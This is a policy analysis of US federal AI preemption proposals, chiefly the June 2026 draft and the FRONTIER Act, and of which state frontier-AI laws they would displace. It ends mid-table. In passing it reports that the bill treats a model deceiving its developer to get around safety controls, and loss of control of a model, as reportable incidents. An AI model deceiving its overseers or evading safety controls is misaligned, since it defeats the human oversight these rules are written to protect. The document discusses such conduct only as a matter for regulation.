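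The fate of other laws was less certain. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived as a rule about deployment. But if it required a company to train or test its model differently before release, the company could have argued that it was a rule about development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

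The federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had not renewed them, developers would have faced only whatever state rules remained. But the draft barred states from "continuing in effect" their laws on AI development, as well as from enforcing them, so developers could have argued that SB 53 had lapsed and California would have to pass it again.

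Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft took the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". That fairly describes the preemption clause but leaves out the audits, which would have raised the standard in California and New York. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

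Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO was among its critics (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors faced a more immediate problem in Congress, where the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

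### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier AI provisions and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table shows the main changes, based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and accounts of the June draft.

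| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
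| Outside checks | IVO every six months | Annual audit, plus ongoing IVO assessment for developers with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in spending |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |

The new thresholds were partly a response to criticism. Under the June draft, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any of the new duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, calls this the "Ilya loophole". The July bill makes every frontier developer publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue, a change the post welcomes. But a laboratory with no revenue would still not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. The post estimates that only about five companies would need an IVO.

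The bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers required to have a framework could then no longer decide entirely for themselves what to include, as they can under the state laws. How much this improved safety would depend on the official, since an administration that wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard could set undemanding requirements.

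The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 grants no comparable power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Violations could cost a developer $10 million a day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

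The bill also returned to some of the states' definitions. Harm again had to arise from a single incident to count as catastrophic, and a model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls again counted as an incident if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, so the federal duty to report would be broader than California's in that respect.

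The narrower preemption clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

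The July clause's lack of an expiry date could also hurt states. The June draft would have taken more power from them, but only for three years. The July clause covers fewer subjects, but if it is permanent, states would need a new act of Congress to regain control of them, and Congress seldom passes such acts.

Several pressures probably explain why the federal offer improved so much in a year. As defensive preemption theory would predict, companies had more reason to accept federal duties by July 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was less than six months from taking effect. Republicans also had only 53 Senate seats, so any serious proposal outside a budget bill had to offer Democrats something. Mythos helps explain why sponsors offered rules on catastrophic risk rather than, say, AI in hiring.

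### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the proposed "floor preemption", the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in force. Trahan had not published the text by 29 November.

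According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require more reporting of safety incidents. Developers would face extra disclosure and audit requirements if they used AI to create its own successors largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

A federal floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal one were longer. Laws that are stricter in some respects and weaker in others would be harder to compare. For example, a federal act could require better audits than Illinois does but lack the state's whistleblower protection. A court could preserve that protection if it compared the laws provision by provision, but might not if it compared them as a whole. HIPAA, the medical privacy law, reduces this problem by defining what makes a state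 rule "more stringent", and Trahan's bill would need a similar definition.

The redraft gives up much of what the industry wanted from preemption. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" Under a floor, companies would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. At the same event, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company that met such a federal standard would already meet most state ones, so the industry would get something close to a uniform rule without a ceiling.

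H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill, which will compete with several others. Lieu plans to promote a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The new House will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator.

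Even if every Democrat supported Trahan's bill, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Trump could then veto it, and an override would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. Losing Obernolte would make those votes harder to find. Republicans who want a ceiling face a similar obstacle, because Democratic leaders will control which bills reach the floor. A deadlock would leave the state laws in place, and more may follow. Fiefia won a seat in Utah's Senate, the chamber where his bill died, and plans to bring it back in 2027.

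## What the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would remove and what it would leave

Trahan has released only a summary of her redraft, so only the July bill's effect on state law can be worked out word by word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) displaces state law by subject, as the cigarette and spam clauses do, but its subjects are fairly narrow. States would lose most of their power to make developers disclose information about catastrophic risk, but they would probably keep the power to ban a dangerous model outright.

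### What developers would owe the federal government

The bill places frontier developers in three tiers according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet all the requirements for the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
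| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework, an annual audit, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and a register of owners |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

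The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. The bill counts them as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite being quite dangerous. The developer must reply in writing to any corrections the IVO recommends, but the bill does not directly require it to make them. Trahan's November revisions would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

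Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed an emergency order to suspend a model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also give developers some protection from the federal government. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which Bullock says in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by following the procedure for emergency orders.

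### The three subjects closed to the states

Section 9 says no state or locality may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, having outsiders assess how a developer manages that risk, and reporting incidents to a government body.

The section preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. It also preserves protections for minors, rules on a state's own use of AI, and rules for those who use or deploy AI systems, as long as they place no duties on developers over a model's training, evaluation or release.

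This comes close to the "one-to-one" trade that Bullock recommended when he criticised the June draft. Under that trade, Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal ones. The table applies both versions to five laws that a state might want to use after the federal act passed.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report incidents within 24 hours | Falls for incidents before release; unclear for later ones | Falls |
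| A developer with no federal audit duty must hire an auditor | Probably falls | Falls |
| Nobody may release an unreasonably dangerous model | Unclear | Survives section 9 |
| Companies may not punish AI workers who report dangers | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Victims may sue a developer for careless testing | Survives | Survives section 9 |

### A shorter deadline for incident reports

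The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, compared with 15 days for most incidents in the June draft. If a state required the report within 24 hours so that its emergency services could prepare, a developer could obey both laws by meeting the shorter deadline. Section 9 would still preempt the state law, because it bars states from adding obligations in this area whether or not they conflict with federal law.

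Section 9 would also stop states from requiring reports that the federal government does not require. The bill's term "critical safety incident" covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The preemption clause uses a wider category, "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which includes the "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

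Suppose a developer found that a filter for questions about nerve agents had been switched off for a week, but nobody had misused the model. The developer would probably have no federal duty to report this as an incident, and no state could create one.

The sponsors do not explain the difference. In its summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies", but the preempted category covers more than the federal reporting duty. The sponsors may have wanted to stop states from evading the clause by renaming the same events as near misses or safety failures. But the category also covers incidents unrelated to catastrophe. If a state required the developer of a medical chatbot to report dangerous advice to the health department, the developer could argue that section 9 blocked the rule.

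Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that courts might apply the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers. A judge could avoid that result by reading the clause's general words in light of its heading, which refers to "frontier AI", and the serious examples that follow those words. A state could also place a safety duty on hospitals that use a chatbot, because the bill preserves rules for deployers. Using the defined term in both places would remove the doubt, though it would also let states collect reports of near misses.

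### An audit for a developer that owes no federal one

A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue would face no federal audit requirement. A state could not require an audit either, because section 9 protects "artificial intelligence developers" of any size, and the bill defines that term to include anyone who trains or owns a model.

The medical device clause would give a different result, because it displaces state rules only where a federal requirement applies to the device. Section 9 has no such condition, so it could leave the laboratory without any audit duty, much as ERISA for a time left New York's pregnant workers without protection from discrimination in their benefits.

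The gap could grow because Commerce can raise the revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. Each increase would release more developers from federal duties without giving the states power over them.

States may have more freedom to audit developers of smaller models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. Under a literal reading, a state audit of a model below 10²⁶ operations would not concern catastrophic risk, even if the auditor was checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would reply that section 9 refers to "an AI model", not just frontier models. The literal reading seems stronger because the definition would apply to the whole act.

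### A ban on releasing a dangerous model

If a state revived the release ban in New York's original RAISE Act, section 9 would not apply, because the ban does not require disclosure, an outside assessment or an incident report.

The June draft is harder to apply. It preserved state rules on deployment, but its definition of development included deciding before deployment whether a model was safe enough. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effects, so the ban might have been preempted if developers could comply only by changing how they built their models.

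Section 9 of the July bill would not displace this ban, because the ban lies outside all three areas the section covers. A developer might point out that the exception for deployment rules does not protect duties concerning a model's "release", but a state law needs an exception only if section 9 would otherwise displace it.

Implied preemption is a greater threat. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only temporarily and only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a broader state ban would upset a balance the federal government had deliberately struck. The state's best reply is that the bill makes suspension orders the exclusive means for *federal* officials and places no such limit on states.

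A state also could not impose the ban through a licensing system, because Section 9 forbids states from requiring developers to get certification "or other approval" in connection with a model's release. The state would have to go to court over a particular model. Without its own disclosure law, it would have less warning of which models were dangerous, although its general powers to demand documents in an investigation would probably survive.

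### A whistleblower law

Under the July bill, any member of the public, presumably including employees, could report an incident to Commerce in confidence. But officials would be required to review only the reports that developers submit, and the bill has no whistleblower protection to stop a company from firing an employee for making a report.

A state law against such retaliation should survive, because it protects disclosure by a developer's staff, while Section 9 covers disclosure *by a developer*. A requirement that the company tell an employee how it had dealt with a reported danger would be more likely to be preempted, because the company would then be disclosing its own risk practices.

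The June draft protected only workers who reported a violation of federal AI law. They could get their jobs back and receive double back pay, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Bullock thought this added little, because state laws already protected people who reported lawbreaking, and the draft did not protect those who reported AI work that was legal but could be dangerous. If he is right, employees lost less than it seems when the federal protection was dropped.

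Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, which he plans to reintroduce in 2027, combines several of these duties. Section 9 would probably displace its safety plans and incident reports, but the exception for minors should preserve its child protection plans for chatbots. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. That right should survive because it lies outside the three areas.

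### A negligence suit

The imaginary factory that sued over a blackout would fare better under section 9 than under a clause barring every additional state requirement on catastrophic risk. The factory claims that the developer, which tested its model for only two days, should have tested for longer, and a duty to test is not a duty to disclose, hire an outside auditor or report an incident.

The factory would have more trouble with a claim that the developer should have *warned* power companies about what its model could do. That duty would require the developer to disclose information about catastrophic risk, which is one of the preempted areas. The developer would cite *Cipollone* and *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court read "requirement" to include duties enforced through damages suits.

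The factory can answer that negligence law applies to everyone, and that section 9 preserves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers. A similar argument about general duties failed in *Riegel*, but the device clause has no such exception. *Altria*, the "light" cigarettes case, also helps the factory, because the Court considered the state's general rule against deception rather than the smokers' particular health claim. The warning claim should therefore survive section 9, though a company with billions of dollars at stake would certainly contest it.

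The June draft was clearer about common-law remedies. It said preemption would not "abridge or alter" them, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) included product liability claims among these remedies. The sponsors may have dropped the sentence because the narrower July clause seemed not to need it, but a developer could still argue in court that they meant to remove the protection.

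Implied preemption would remain possible in either kind of suit, because the exceptions govern only how courts read section 9. The developer's argument would be weak on testing, since no federal official would have approved its testing plan or authorised its model's release, whereas the FDA approved the design of Riegel's catheter in detail. A favourable IVO report would be only a private organisation's opinion. The developer could show it to the jury as evidence of care, but it should not block the suit.

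### Whether "new" spares the laws already in force

Section 9 bars "new" obligations but doesn't specify the date after which an obligation counts as new. California could argue that the word refers to duties created after the federal act, so SB 53 would remain in force. The drafting history supports this reading, because the June draft barred states from continuing their existing laws on AI development, and the sponsors replaced that wording.

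Developers would reply that the clause also bars states from "enforcing" a forbidden law, which suggests that it covers existing laws. On this reading, "new" means additional to what federal law requires. The sponsors write in their summary that they aimed the clause at state frontier laws, naming SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples.

The summary would not be part of the law. The word "enforce" would still have a purpose under California's reading, because it would stop a state from applying a law it passed later. California's reading gives "new" its more natural meaning, but it would defeat the sponsors' stated aim, and courts no longer reliably resolve such doubts in the states' favour. The outcome in court is hard to predict, but Congress could settle the question by adding a date.

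The meaning of "new" would also affect future state laws. If it refers to time, SB 53 would survive, but a state could not later copy the federal duties into its own statute. If it means "additional", a state could copy them, and SB 53 would lose only the parts that are stricter than federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, so even on California's reading, a developer could argue that the requirement is new because it starts after the federal act.

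If the bill preempts existing state laws, it would do so immediately, because it sets no later start date for section 9. Developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model from the start, but they would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and IVO assessments would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed the first IVO able to do them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for these assessments to take years to develop. Food manufacturers had a similar gap between state and federal requirements after Congress displaced Vermont's food label.

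The July text also drops the June draft's three-year sunset, which Trahan's office had said would force Congress to stay engaged. Fiefia still objected to a three-year period in December, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports. Without a sunset, both the preemption and the federal duties would be permanent, so developers could not avoid audits by waiting for the requirement to expire. Congress could keep that benefit and put an expiry date only on section 9.

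### What state attorneys general could enforce

State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if they opted in. They would receive incident reports, edited copies of audits, and referrals from IVOs. They could also sue for the same penalties as the federal government, which are far larger than the damages states can recover under HIPAA.

However, opting in depends on federal regulations. The bill requires Commerce to write rules on frameworks and IVOs within 180 days, but provides only that it "may" write rules on how states opt in. An administration that disliked state enforcement could delay the opt-in rules, and a court would then have to decide whether states could opt in without them.

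The federal government could also block a state's case by filing its own. If the US attorney general had already sued a developer over a violation, a state could not sue that developer for it. If the federal suit came later, the state's suit would stop and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A lenient administration could probably end a strong state case by suing the developer itself and settling for a small penalty.

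The bill does not give injured people a right to sue for violations. A state might create one by making violations of the federal rules violations of state law too, as California did with food labels. If "new" means additional to federal law, section 9 should allow this, because the state would be adding a remedy, not an obligation. The most useful federal duty would be the requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. If the factory's developer had promised a month of testing and stopped after two days, the factory could then seek damages.

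The effect of such suits would depend on how much Commerce required developers to promise in their frameworks, because the suits would rest on broken promises. A claim that a developer had misled Commerce in an incident report would probably fail under *Buckman*, because the developer owes the duty to report truthfully only to a federal agency.

### Immunity for the outside assessors

The bill would completely remove one group of state claims. If a licensed IVO assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could not sue the IVO under state law. The exceptions in section 9 would not preserve these claims, because the immunity is in section 5.

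Victims could sue the IVO only under federal law, and only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and could not obtain the IVO's documents before it had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed the federal rules would win automatically. The factory could not bring this claim, since it lost only money.

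The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies. Congress set up a compensation programme for people seriously injured by those products, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

Some protection for IVOs is defensible, because an IVO might earn a few million dollars for assessing a model that could cause billions in damage, and competent firms might refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The June draft also shielded IVOs, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. But Bullock's criticism of Illinois's audits suggests a drawback. Auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, and he thinks that in time only the uncertain prospect of tort suits would discourage companies from hiring the most lenient ones.

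Federal licensing would partly replace that pressure. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified lacked adequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But revocation would not compensate victims, and it would depend on Commerce's willingness to act. Capping damages and requiring insurance would protect IVOs from ruin while leaving more claims available than the immunity does. The immunity does not cover developers or the auditors who carry out the annual compliance checks, so state suits against them could continue.

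### If Congress displaced only weaker state laws

Trahan has not published the wording of her proposed floor, so we assume that it would displace a state duty only if that duty is weaker than the federal duty on the same point.

The 24-hour deadline would then survive, but California's 15-day deadline would not. The state would lose little, since developers would have to report to Commerce within 72 hours and California could opt in to receive the reports.

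The state audit requirement should also survive for a laboratory that has no federal audit duty, because it demands more than federal law does. The laboratory might object that Congress had exempted small companies to encourage competition, and that an extra audit would burden it without protecting anyone. A definition like HIPAA's, based on whether a state rule gives people greater protection, would defeat that objection.

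As under the July bill, the clause would not cover the ban on release or the whistleblower law. The ban would also be safer from implied preemption, because if Congress let states exceed its standards, it could hardly have meant the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to be a ceiling on state rules. The same reasoning would protect the factory's suit against the developer.

A state law letting the factory sue a careless IVO would be harder to save from preemption. It would protect victims better than federal law does, but it would conflict with the immunity in section 5. Changing section 9 would not remove that immunity, so courts would probably still dismiss the suit unless Trahan also rewrites section 5.

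## Whether a federal transparency law would strengthen or weaken frontier-risk rules

People on both sides of the fight over AI preemption now say they want national rules for frontier models. They disagree about how much power states should give up in exchange. Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare a federal law with the three existing state laws or with the laws states would otherwise write over the next decade.

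### The cost of following many state laws

The most familiar argument for preemption is that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute also fears that a patchwork would disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

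The available figures provide little information about frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Very few of them dealt with catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of what SB 53 costs a developer.

The cost of complying with separate state laws depends on how many there are and how much they overlap. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each state's frontier law required five full-time employees at $300,000 a year each. Three laws would cost a developer $4.5 million a year, and 50 would cost $75 million. The $75 million would be a serious burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, but less than 1% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion a year on AI. Complying with the three present laws probably costs less than $4.5 million, because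 New York and Illinois borrowed so much from California that a developer can reuse most of its documents.

The cost argument is therefore mainly about laws that states have not yet passed. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, illustrated how state rules can diverge by telling the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also worried that small businesses might withdraw from a state whose rules were too difficult. Frontier laws raise this problem less than most, since their heaviest duties fall on very large companies.

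Supporters of preemption also think Congress should act before the conflicts appear. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom at the same May event as Huddleston. He is probably right about the politics, since each new state law gives more legislators something to defend.

### Whether catastrophic risk is a federal job

The law scholar Kevin Frazier made a different argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025 (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He pointed out that AI has made biological weapons easier to create, while defences have not improved as quickly. He concluded that regulating frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government, and that states may not step in just because Congress has done nothing.

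This overstates current law, because states keep their general power over public safety until Congress displaces it. It is more persuasive as policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an economic theory under which the most local government able to manage an issue should handle it. No single state could manage an engineered epidemic. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his own frontier AI bill, told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

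But a good reason for Congress to act is not by itself a reason to block state rules. The National Security Agency can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks whether or not California makes the developer publish a safety framework. SB 53 also lets developers withhold details to protect public safety and national security, which should ease any worry among security officials that a state would force a company to reveal something dangerous.

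Frazier's other main objection is that a large state can end up setting rules for everyone. Developers "cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs", so if one state changed how a developer trained its model, people everywhere would get the altered version.

Frazier's argument is strong against state rules on training but weak against state rules on disclosure, because a developer can publish the document California requires without changing its model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore fits his reasoning poorly. It would displace state disclosure rules, which barely affect training, but leave states free to ban the release of a dangerous model, which could affect training a great deal. Frazier himself would let states require disclosure "in particular contexts" and regulate how people use AI.

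### What a federal agency could add

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, makes what is probably the best argument for a federal law. He thinks AI may create severe national security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government could then regulate it as needed. He argues that the government can't recruit the experts and gain the experience for this in a few months, so he wants Congress to start now, even if the first federal rules closely resemble state rules.

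He uses Elon Musk's company xAI to show a gap in state laws. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, yet xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company say more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for frameworks, and the July bill includes a similar power.

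Audits need even more expertise. The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not explicitly empower any state agency to define it. The June draft would have put a federal centre with $100 million a year in charge of licensing auditors and writing rules about their conflicts of interest. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill would also require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the outside assessors were independent of the AI industry.

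Schruers said legislators first have to decide what an AI audit measures and against which standard, a difficulty that applies to any audit law. A federal agency is better placed than Illinois to answer those questions, though the international standards bodies Schruers suggested using could help either.

None of this requires preemption. Congress could fund the centre, license the auditors and leave every state law in place. Illinois could then require its developers to hire a federally licensed auditor, without having to judge auditors' competence itself. But enough Republicans and companies may demand preemption in exchange for supporting the federal programme that Congress might have to decide how much state power to override to get it.

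The value of a federal transparency law depends on the officials who administer it. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, but argues that the legal powers would still be there when officials became willing to use them. That is a good reason to create the powers early, but states would have to give up their own as soon as the law took effect.

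### What states would give up

States wrote the first frontier AI laws while Congress was debating whether to stop them. The federal bills copy much from those laws, so supporters of preemption can argue that the state experiment has worked and that Congress should now apply its results nationally. But if Congress bars states from regulating frontier AI, they can no longer try out improvements for Congress to copy.

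Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress stalled. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said the labour federation would applaud serious federal regulation but opposed any attempt to restrict what states can do. In May 2025, before any of the three frontier laws had passed, 40 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the ten-year moratorium.

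The June draft offered outside assessments more demanding than any state's, so some of the criticism went too far. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Her objection is fairer if she meant child safety and civil rights, where it offered much less.

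The critics have a stronger case about risks that nobody has yet written rules for, and Trahan's own bill supports them. In July she introduced what Bullock and others considered the strongest AI safety bill so far. By November, as Lau and colleagues describe, she was adding disclosure duties on recursive self-improvement. If the July text had already become law, a state that noticed the gap could not have required those disclosures itself.

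Supporters of the bill reply that outside assessors can adapt faster than legislators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. An assessor could start asking about a new danger without waiting for Congress. But the bill requires outside assessment only for the very largest developers, and its sponsors describe the new federal official's rulemaking power as "narrow".

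A federal duty that nobody enforced would cause a more immediate problem. States would have lost their own rules, and the public would get little in return. The Commerce Department appears to have failed to publish its list of onerous state laws, which is not an encouraging precedent. A department can be even slower to write rules it was never keen on.

### Bullock's trade

Bullock holds an unusual pair of views: Congress urgently needs to act, and it should have rejected the June draft. He called one-to-one preemption, limited to transparency, audits and incident reports, "a very reasonable compromise" and thought a clear amendment along these lines would win over most of the draft's critics in AI safety.

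He rejected the draft because it would have preempted all state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. He thought this would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law. It might also have displaced child safety rules for chatbots in states such as Idaho. Such laws have strong political support, and the draft offered their backers very little.

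He is more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He regards SB 53 and its successors as foundations for later rules. As models become more capable and their dangers harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. States have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress enacted the draft and then did not revisit it, the country might be stuck indefinitely with a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework".

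The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 are his main evidence that doing nothing is dangerous too. He takes no position on whether the decision of 12 June was wise, but says officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, used powers never designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. He expects that, without legislation, the executive branch and the security agencies will keep handling such cases one at a time, with doubtful legal authority and little public accountability. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supported the July bill for a related reason, hoping it would build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles".

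The Fable 5 case shows why Congress should set a procedure for emergency orders, with written findings and a hearing. It supports the rest of the federal bill much less. No state law caused the episode, and Congress could give a developer a fair hearing without displacing SB 53.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a blog post answering Bullock, calls the June clause "extremely narrow", where he had called it "sweeping". The post raises the concern that Congress cannot make a deal when the parties disagree about what the deal is. The sponsors largely settled this dispute in July by listing the three subjects on which they meant to displace state law. Bullock then called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted that it still had flaws.

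His worry about getting stuck with a 2026 framework also applies to the July bill, and in one way more strongly, because the bill's preemption has no expiry date. How serious this is depends on whether states would pass much better laws, as he forecasts. The record is mixed. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act and Utah's bill died, but Illinois went further than either California or New York.

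*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an earlier article for the Institute for Law & AI, proposed dividing authority gradually. States would regulate first, and Congress would then displace narrow categories of state law in response to actual problems, repeating the process over several years. This would suit a fast-changing technology if Congress kept returning to the subject. It would also give states time to discover which rules work. Companies, however, would not know for years which state rules would last.

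### What the companies have asked for

By May 2026, major technology companies were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would displace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the leading AI developers have not all wanted the same terms.

OpenAI asked for preemption in a March 2025 filing with the White House science office, proposing relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Frazier cites the filing for its forecast of the harm that differing state laws might do. In its own filing that month, Google also urged federal action to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier development. In September 2025, Meta set up a super PAC, a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, to help state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

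Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that Congress should set a federal transparency standard, which could then supersede state laws. The company endorsed SB 53 that September. Its position was closer to Bullock's trade than to a defence of permanent state power.

The disagreement has also reached election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes preemption unless Congress also passes strong safeguards.

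These positions partly reflect commercial interests. A developer that already publishes a detailed framework loses little from a law requiring one, and benefits if its rivals have to do the same. A developer that expects stricter state laws has more reason to accept a federal law, as the theory of defensive preemption predicts. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, and neither CCIA nor any frontier developer was among them.

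### Six ways to divide the work

Congress has more choices than leaving state laws alone or displacing them. The table compares six designs, several of which it could combine.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stricter state rules, including future ones | Companies may still face several sets of rules |
| Narrow preemption | State power over every subject not listed | States cannot improve the rules on the listed subjects |
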